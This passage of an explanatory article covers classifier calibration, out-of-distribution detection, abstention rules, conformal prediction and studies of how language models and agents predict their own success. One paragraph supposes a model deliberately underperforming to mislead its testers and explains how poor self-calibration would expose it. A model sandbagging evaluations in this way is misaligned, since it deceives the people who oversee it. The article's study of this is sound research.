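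Guo and colleagues offered an explanation based on training, though they did not claim to have proved it. The usual training objective penalizes a network by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9%, for instance, cuts the penalty from 0.010 to 0.001. The network can do this by making all its scores larger, which has the same effect as multiplying the input by 10 in the two-class example. In one of their training runs, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

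Their remedy was *temperature scaling*, which divides all the scores by one number $T$ before applying softmax. With two classes, a difference of 5 between the scores gives 99.3% confidence, but $T = 2.5$ reduces the difference to 2, which gives 88%. The highest score remains the highest, so the answers and accuracy don't change. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on data held out from training. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

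Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose 88% is the right confidence for familiar images with a difference of 5. Blurred images might have a difference of 4, which the same $T$ turns into 83% confidence. If the model is right on only 60% of the blurred images, its confidence is 23 points too high, and correcting that would take a $T$ of about 10. Developers can't find this value from the familiar images, which contain no information about how much blurring will reduce accuracy.

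Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how much this matters. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength, and replaced some entries in data on online advertisement clicks with random ones. Besides temperature scaling, they tested *ensembles*, which average the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starts. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for the median altered data set, then the level that the worst quarter reached or exceeded.

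| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 12.7 / 28.8 | 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.7 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 10.2 / 16.4 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7 / 13.5 | 11.3 / 14.9 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Temperature scaling still helped with photographs, but less when the distortion did more harm. On CIFAR-10 it removed about 60% of the median error and under 40% of the error at the upper level. On the click data it made calibration worse. This can happen if a model is slightly underconfident on familiar data, because the best $T$ for that data is below 1, which raises the model's confidence on every input.

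Ensembles did best on photographs, presumably because separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, which lowers the average probability. They did not help on the click data by this measure. Running ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as running one, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

### What larger models changed

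The networks in these experiments are small and old by current standards, and the finding that larger networks are worse calibrated may not apply to later designs. To make the comparison fair, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares newer families of models both before and after temperature scaling, because a general tendency towards high or low confidence can hide other differences between them.

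Newer classifiers still had difficulty with data that differed from their training data, as the calibration errors in *ODP-Bench* showed. Li and colleagues tested a related ability, telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The largest model they tested was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision model trained on images from across the internet.

Larger models and more varied training data helped because these models learn more features, including some that separate familiar objects from new ones. But on a hard set of unfamiliar photographs, performance improved slowly with model size. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues gave a linear classifier the model's internal features and labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a developer would not normally have. Even with the largest model, the classifier misranked more than 5% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar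 images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might do better.

Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images across 14 image models. At those thresholds, scores based on the models' outputs, including softmax confidence, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Something similar happened with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its confidence passed the same kind of threshold on over 92% of examples from a data set built for a different task. It also passed on over 95% of examples from another collection, but this is weaker evidence of a fault because that collection tests the task BART was trained on, so its answers may well have been correct. A later section covers the confidence that language models express in words.

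More data of the same kind may not help. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a network to recognize planes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical method that accounts for uncertainty about the layer's settings. As they added examples of these three classes, that uncertainty shrank, and the network became worse at recognizing when an image belonged to none of them. Ensembles have the same limitation in principle, because enough data can lead all their networks to give the same answer. After training on many dogs, the networks could give the same answer for a horse as well, even though none of them had been trained on horses.

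Scale therefore seems to help mainly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. A model trained on more kinds of images makes fewer confident errors, even if it is just as overconfident on inputs that are still unfamiliar. But these remaining inputs may be the ones that most resemble familiar inputs, where high confidence is hardest to avoid.

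## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* can reduce the harm from a classifier's misplaced confidence by stopping it from answering. The detector computes a score for each input, and the system answers only when the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system returns no answer or passes the case to a person. Developers usually have to build the detector from the classifier's own training data, because they can't collect examples of a situation they haven't foreseen.

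### What the detectors compute

The simplest score is one the classifier already produces, its highest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) tested it on vision, language and speech recognition tasks in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Correctly classified examples tended to have higher maximum probabilities than misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. A detector can use this difference even when all the probabilities are too high. For example, the CIFAR-10 network in the last section was far too confident about house numbers, but its average confidence was lower on them (80%) than on new photographs of its own classes (95%). A threshold between the two may therefore separate many of the images. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability is misleading when viewed on its own.

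Other detectors measure distance. The last layer before the scores turns each input into a list of numbers, its *features*, and inputs of the same class usually end up close together. The most common score of this type uses the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$s(x) = -\min_c \,(e(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $e(x)$ is the input's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix describing how much the features normally vary within a class. An input far from every class gets a low score. The matrix makes a deviation count for more if it is in an unusual direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 1. Being 10 units off in the first adds $(10/10)^2 = 1$ to the squared distance, and being 10 units off in the second adds 100.

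A *generative model* learns how common different inputs are instead of which label goes with each. A detector can then flag any input to which the model assigns a low likelihood, but this method can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of generative model on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and the models assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. One model needed 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the model assigned a typical house number a likelihood about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

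One explanation is that the most likely single input need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. Similarly, each image of a house number might be very likely even though such images practically never turn up among photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) find this implausible, because nobody would expect a house number in CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, however large it grew. They think the models are wrong about how likely house numbers are. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that *normalizing flows*, one of the types of model that fail, seem to learn mainly how neighbouring pixels relate to each other,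 and these patterns aren't specific to animals and vehicles.

### Accuracy of the alarms

Researchers usually compare detectors by the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve equals

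$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x) > s(x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(x) = s(x')\big)$$

for a random familiar input $x$ and a random unfamiliar input $x'$. This is the AUC of the earlier sections, applied to familiarity instead of disease. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. In a 2018 test listed in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), softmax probability separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.899, and the Mahalanobis score reached 0.939.

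The AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but the people who handle the alarms need to know how many will be right. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of at least 0.90. The table shows its results on 100,000 inputs.

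| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% | 500 |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% | 5 |

When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, about five in six alarms are false, because familiar inputs outnumber unfamiliar ones 99 to 1. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. Still, only about 0.05% of the inputs the detector lets through are unfamiliar, compared with 1% of all inputs. Whether this reduction justifies 4,950 false alarms per 100,000 inputs depends on how much trouble each one causes.

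### The critique by Li and colleagues

The table assumes a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors can't be relied on for this because they don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Softmax probability measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of its labels to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are in a network trained only to separate those labels. An input from a different source can appear normal on both measures.

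Li and colleagues' network for planes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with about 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs and cats overlapped. When they used the Mahalanobis score to tell dogs from the familiar images, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. A different distance formula would hardly help, since dogs and cats are in nearly the same part of the network's feature space.

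Softmax probability has the same difficulty, because the network computes it from those features. A small network trained on cars and trucks was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Networks can also assign low probabilities to familiar inputs, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects. Probability-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a hard set of unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

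To find out how much of the failure was due to the features, Li and colleagues compared the detectors with an *oracle*, the linear classifier from the last section that learns from images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. They used the features of four ImageNet networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, and tested the oracle on images it had not seen. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder collections. They attribute these mistakes to unfamiliar images whose features can't be distinguished from those of familiar images.

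The ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues limited the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognizing textures, plants and animals from the other two collections as unfamiliar. Developers who don't know which unfamiliar inputs a program will meet therefore can't tell which features to keep.

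The oracle comparison may be a little unfair to ordinary detectors. A classifier trained on two collections can use any difference between them, including camera type or image compression, which a detector should not depend on. Still, the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and another study found a similar one. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors in 19 settings, using seven data sets of images, text and documents. A classifier trained with labels distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector built from familiar data alone closed the gap. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so it provides modest support.

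Balachandran also found that a very bad score can come from a faulty test. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents, which is much worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The dog example doesn't have this fault, because the training set contained only planes, cats and trucks.

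The critique matters most for unfamiliar inputs that look like familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports tests on eight single-domain image collections. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, a Mahalanobis detector using a separate "teacher" network wrongly accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of images of new classes from the same domain. In a hospital, such a detector would probably notice a holiday photograph among the chest X-rays but would often miss a lung disease that the classifier had never trained on, which is much more likely to hurt someone than accepting the photograph.

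### What theory rules out and what it allows

Better engineering can't remove the problem completely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for practically any score, some other sources produce inputs that the score separates from familiar ones no better than chance, even if the developers know exactly how common every familiar input is. A score reduces each input to one number, and a different source can produce the same numbers in the same proportions. Suppose the familiar inputs are rolls of a fair die and the score is the probability of each roll. Every roll of the fair die scores 1/6, and so does every roll of a faulty die that always shows 4. A score that singled out 4 would catch this die but miss one that always shows 3. Several rolls in a row would reveal either faulty die, but a detector has to score each input separately.

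Fang and colleagues studied when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone, meaning that its error approaches the lowest possible as the training data grow. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources. Overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one obstacle, but learning can be impossible even without it. They concluded that people should not expect a universal detector and should design different detectors for different circumstances.

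*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection becomes learnable under assumptions that may often hold. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, a detector can accept inputs within $\tau$ of some training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. If the two kinds of input are separate but can be arbitrarily close, learning may be impossible, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many ways of dividing the space. Detection is still learnable without a minimum distance if the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes gradually.

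Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on popular benchmarks because those benchmarks have favourable properties. Photographs of dogs and cats lack these properties. The photographs look different, but the distance between their features is close to zero in a network trained to classify planes, cats and trucks.

### Knowing the likely shift

Detection is also easier if developers know roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $q(x)$ the density of unfamiliar ones, and $\pi$ the share that are unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule,

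$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1 - \pi)\, p(x)}$$

For a fixed $\pi$, this depends only on the *likelihood ratio* $q(x)/p(x)$. A generative model provides only $p(x)$, so it can misclassify an input even if it models the familiar data perfectly.

In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true density of the familiar inputs flags −3 as unlikely. But −3 is even less likely to come from the other curve, so it is almost certainly familiar. Ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio treats lower numbers as more familiar and gives an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the familiar density alone.

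Zhang and Wischik therefore defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Zhang and colleagues agree that it is optimal when developers have correctly specified the source of unfamiliar inputs, but they point out that it is less able to detect inputs from other sources. In the example, an input of −10 would look extremely familiar, although it is implausible under both curves.

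Developers who don't know $q(x)$ can use examples instead. In *outlier exposure*, they collect a large and varied set of other inputs and train the classifier to divide its probability evenly between its classes when given them. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to do better than others, but only if the examples are complete and representative. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that fully representative examples are hard to find in practice.

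Li and colleagues measured what happens when the unfamiliar examples used in training differ from the inputs a classifier later receives. Outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 classifier recognize most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on altered or newly collected images of its own classes, because training had made it less certain about anything unusual. In another experiment, they added a class for everything else to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans into that class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

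A hospital can use these methods to catch mistakes it expects, such as a knee X-ray sent to the program for chest X-rays. Such mistakes count as foreseen situations here because someone had to anticipate them. In situations nobody anticipated, the methods work only to the extent that the inputs happen to resemble the examples.

### Error as the better target

A bank that reads cheques by software wants to avoid wrong payments, whether or not the handwriting is familiar. This aim can conflict with the aim of stopping unfamiliar inputs, because a system may be right on some unfamiliar cases and wrong on some familiar ones. The system from the first section is right on 99% of cases inside its design range and 40% of cases outside it, and 5% of cases fall outside. Out of 10,000 cases, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would stop 500, of which 300 would have been wrong and 200 right. It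 would also let through the 95 errors on familiar cases. A perfect detector of errors would stop all 395 wrong answers and no others.

Whether flagging an input is a mistake depends on whether the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs or to avoid errors. If a classifier is unsure about a photograph because it contains several objects, flagging it is sensible for avoiding errors but wrong for finding unfamiliar inputs. Flagging every X-ray from another hospital correctly identifies unfamiliar inputs, but it is unnecessary for avoiding errors if the program reads them correctly. Li and colleagues recommend that developers decide which inputs a model should handle and which it should flag. Training it to be uncertain about every difference makes it worse at inputs it could have handled.

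Detecting errors on familiar data is also a more settled problem than detecting unfamiliar inputs. In tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, simple probability scores were best at detecting errors for both main types of network, but the best detector of unfamiliar inputs depended on the type of network and how different the inputs were. The researchers could predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of a network's features, without any unfamiliar data. Using the shortlist recovered 55–80% of the performance lost by always using the best single detector.

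Detecting likely errors can't fully replace detecting unfamiliar inputs, however. Developers learn how a system's confidence relates to error from cases with known answers, and they have no such cases from a source they haven't encountered. Its confidence on unfamiliar inputs is therefore unchecked, which is a reason for caution even when that confidence is high. It seems best to design the system to avoid errors, and to treat unfamiliarity as a warning that its estimate of error may be wrong.

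### Chow's rule

Once a system has an estimate of its chance of being right, it needs a rule for when to answer. The standard one is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters. Let a wrong answer cost 1, an abstention cost $c$, and a right answer nothing. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected cost of answering is

$$p \times 0 + (1 - p) \times 1 = 1 - p$$

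Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when $1 - p \le c$, that is, when

$$p \ge 1 - c$$

If passing a cheque to a clerk costs a tenth as much as a wrong payment, the software should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. With two possible answers, the more likely one is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the software should never abstain if passing the cheque to a clerk costs at least half as much as a wrong payment.

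The rule gives the lowest expected cost if $p$ is the true probability. In practice the system has to use its confidence instead. Suppose it gives unfamiliar inputs a confidence of 99% but is right on only 40% of them. With $c = 0.1$ it answers, because 99% is above the threshold of 90%. The expected cost appears to be 0.01 but is actually 0.60, six times the cost of abstaining. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. It would have to be above 99% for the system to abstain on these inputs, and the system would then also abstain on every familiar input with a confidence of 99%.

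An OOD detector could override the rule on such inputs, but whether this reduces the total loss depends on how rare they are. The next table uses the earlier detector, which flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. The system is right on 99% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and $c$ is 0.1. False alarms are assumed to be equally likely for right and wrong answers. Losses are per 10,000 inputs, with each wrong answer counting as 1.

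| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Cost if the system always answers | Cost if it abstains at every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 395 | 200 |
| 1% | 159 | 156 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 146 |

When unforeseen situations make up 5% of inputs, the detector halves the cost. At 1%, false alarms cancel almost all of this benefit, and at 0.1% the system would do better without the detector. These results also depend on $c$, the cost of abstaining. If $c$ were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the detector would reduce the cost at 1% from 159 to 109. To decide whether to install a detector, a developer therefore needs to estimate how often unforeseen situations will occur, and testing tends to get this frequency wrong.

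### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule depends on trustworthy confidence. *Conformal prediction* is a method that offers a guarantee without it. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The steps are as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ examples with known answers that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the model did on it, such as 1 minus the probability of the right label.
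3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. To allow a share $\alpha$ of misses, take the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.7. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives an X-ray a 95% probability of pneumonia, the set contains only "pneumonia". If the probability is 60%, the set contains both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The hospital can treat this as an abstention and ask a doctor.

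The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, or slightly more if there are ties. This is true even if the model is bad or its confidence is poorly calibrated, although a bad model produces larger sets.

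"Of the same kind" here means *exchangeable*: reordering the cases would not change the probability of the whole collection, so nothing identifies which case is new. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but a case from a different source usually isn't exchangeable with them, and then the guarantee no longer applies. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 99%, the right label has at most 1%, and a threshold of 0.7 excludes it. On the inputs where the model is 99% confident and 40% accurate, the sets therefore contain the right answer 40% of the time instead of 90%.

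The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it need not hold for a small group of unfamiliar ones, even when such cases are already part of the mix. If 10% of cases are unfamiliar, the sets could contain the right answer for every familiar case and no unfamiliar one, and the average would still be 90%.

Statisticians have adapted the method to shifts, but each version needs some other knowledge in place of exchangeability.

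| Version | What people must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Weighted, for covariate shift | How much more or less common each input has become, and that the right label for a given input hasn't changed |
| Weighted, for label shift | How much more or less common each label has become, and that inputs with a given label still look the same |
| Worst-case | An upper limit on how large the shift can be |
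| Adaptive | The right answers, soon after each prediction |

Suppose children were 10% of the patients whose X-rays set the threshold but are 50% of the patients at a new hospital. The weighted version counts each child's score five times and each adult's about 0.56 times. The weight is the ratio of the new density to the old one, the same likelihood ratio as in detection. For a kind of patient who was absent from the original group, the ratio is infinite, and the method then returns every possible label. That would be the right response, but the method can give it only if someone has worked out that the patient is of a new kind, which again requires detecting unfamiliar inputs.

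The adaptive version avoids this by learning from its mistakes. It changes the permitted share of misses after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so over a long period about 10% of the sets miss, whatever happens to the inputs. The period has to be long, though. If the inputs suddenly change so that 60% of the sets miss, $\alpha_t$ falls by about 0.005 per case and takes around 20 cases to get from 0.1 to zero, at which point the method returns every label. By then about 12 sets will have left out the right answer.

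## How well language models and agents judge their own ability

Conformal prediction chooses from a list of possible answers, but many jobs for language models, such as repairing a program, have no such list. A simpler method is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed, then compare its reply with the result. This comparison is possible whether or not the reply is really about the model itself, a question discussed in an earlier section.

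### Questions of fact

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models propose answers to factual questions and then judge how likely each answer was to be true. They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know" an answer, before proposing one.

Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Models trained to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, did so well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds, their estimates still helped distinguish the questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but were poorly calibrated.

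Newer models have improved, though unevenly. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, the newest of them from the GPT-5 generation. In one test, a model answered a very hard exam question and then answered yes or no when asked whether it knew how to solve it. In another, it gave its confidence as a percentage. All 18 models did better than chance overall, and more advanced models tended to score higher. Most still scored well below a group of 36 people in the two categories that include these tests. Those categories also cover other abilities, such as giving consistent answers about oneself, so the scores only roughly compare how well models and people judge their own ability.

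The scoring of the yes-or-no test is also a little misleading, because it counts how often the model's "yes" or "no" matches the result. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and says "no" every time would score 80% without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Why models guess

A model can give a wrong answer even when its estimate of its own chances is accurate. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blamed this partly on grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining even when $p$ is tiny.

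They proposed telling the model what confidence the test requires, $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worth it when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge t$$

This is Chow's rule expressed in exam marks. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

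| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |
| Answers only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, a model that always answers looks better than one that sometimes declines to answer. Developers who want to rank highly therefore have a reason to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues wanted the main tests to penalize wrong answers, since a separate test for false statements would do little to change that incentive. Their argument leaves open how much of the guessing comes from grading.

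The model that always answers doesn't necessarily overestimate itself. It may correctly estimate that it has a 20% chance of being right on each of the 40 uncertain questions, and still answer because guessing carries no penalty. A user who sees only a fluent answer will probably think the chance is much higher. Better self-estimates wouldn't help, because the problem is how the model uses them.

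In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 data sets of questions that can't be answered, including ones with false premises, missing information or answers that nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

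One plausible explanation is that this kind of training uses problems with known answers, so that a program can check the result. A model trained this way sees few cases in which the correct response is to stop. Those results are from 2025. In an experiment described below, a newer model, GPT-5.5, identified what was wrong with most of the impossible tasks but often didn't respond correctly.

### Predicting success on a task

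Unlike a question of fact, which takes one step, a programming task may take dozens, and the model must judge whether it can complete all of them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In their simplest experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately tried to solve each one.

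Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. In the Claude family, the more capable models overestimated themselves less and made this distinction better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, and several of their models made the distinction better than most of the Claude models.

Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' reasoning for this experiment, because a model that reasons at length could solve a short task before giving its estimate, which would then no longer be a prediction. The results may therefore not hold for models as people normally use them.

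*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones that can run on a consumer device. The models were given command-line tasks, such as configuring a server. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted the task 32 times. The table shows results on an easier set of 100 tasks and a harder set of 89. The predicted rates are the published success rates plus the published overestimates.

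| Model | Easier set: actual / predicted | Overestimate | Harder set: actual / predicted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% / 86% | 13 points | 62.3% / 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% / 77% | 22 points | 31.5% / 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% / 80% | 38 points | 21.6% / 63% | 41 points |

On the easier set, the three models' predictions span 9 points, but their actual success rates span 31. The large model's overestimate is smaller there mainly because it is better at the tasks. From the easier set to the harder one, each model's prediction fell by nearly as much as its success rate. The models seem to judge the difficulty of the tasks fairly well, but their own ability much less accurately.

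On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted success with 88% confidence, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An estimate of 88% would be reasonable for a typical capable model. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predict their own behaviour no better than they predict the behaviour of AI agents in general.

The comparison is weak evidence about size as such, because it includes only one large model, and Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B.

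### Taking on work when failure costs money

An overestimate does harm when it leads a model to attempt something it should have declined. In another of their experiments, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Each model could see its earlier contracts and their results.

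With a chance of success $p$, the expected profit from accepting is

$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times 1 = 2p - 1$$

so a model that doesn't mind risk should accept when $p$ is above one half. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could do half of them. Accepting all nine therefore earned nothing on average, as did declining all nine, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

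GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

Some invented figures show how this is possible. Suppose a model can complete 65% of the contracts in the upper half of its ranking and 35% of those in the lower half. If it accepts everything, the ranking makes no difference and it earns nothing. If it accepts only the upper half, it earns 65 − 35 = 30 cents per contract accepted, or 15 cents per contract offered. Sonnet 3.5 could already rank contracts, but overconfidence had prevented it from using that skill.

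The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to decline more often. But after nine contracts, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50% on average, although it had failed about half the time. Because the models were averse to risk, even a modest drop in their estimates led them to decline many more contracts.

Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. This is a fairly mild requirement, because they inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions, and a very cautious model and a reckless one could both meet it. The finding does show that the estimates were strongly related to the models' decisions, as Kumaran and colleagues found for questions of fact. In this setting, then, correcting the estimates would be the best way to improve the decisions.

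The same errors would hinder a model that was trying to mislead its testers by appearing weak. Suppose it aims to score 40% and estimates that it can do 80% of the tasks. It might then make a real attempt at only half of them. But if it can actually do only 50% of the tasks, it will score 25%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss such a target by enough for testers to notice, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

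### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances better once they have started work. They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real programming problems discussed earlier. The models could use tools up to 70 times per task and gave a new estimate after each use.

All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. The models that used reasoning did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

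Part of this overconfidence may come from the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found in this benchmark. A model that reports high confidence in a correct solution will appear overconfident if the test rejects that solution.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from a different collection, SWE-bench Pro, in which a typical solution changes about four files. For each model, one agent did the work and separate agents running on the same model estimated whether that agent would succeed. An agent estimating in advance could read the code but not run or change it. Others saw the work 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, or reviewed the finished solution. Another reviewer was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

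The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was above the actual success rate.

| Model and actual success rate | Before | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 35 | 12 | 39 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 77 | 45 | 55 | 40 |
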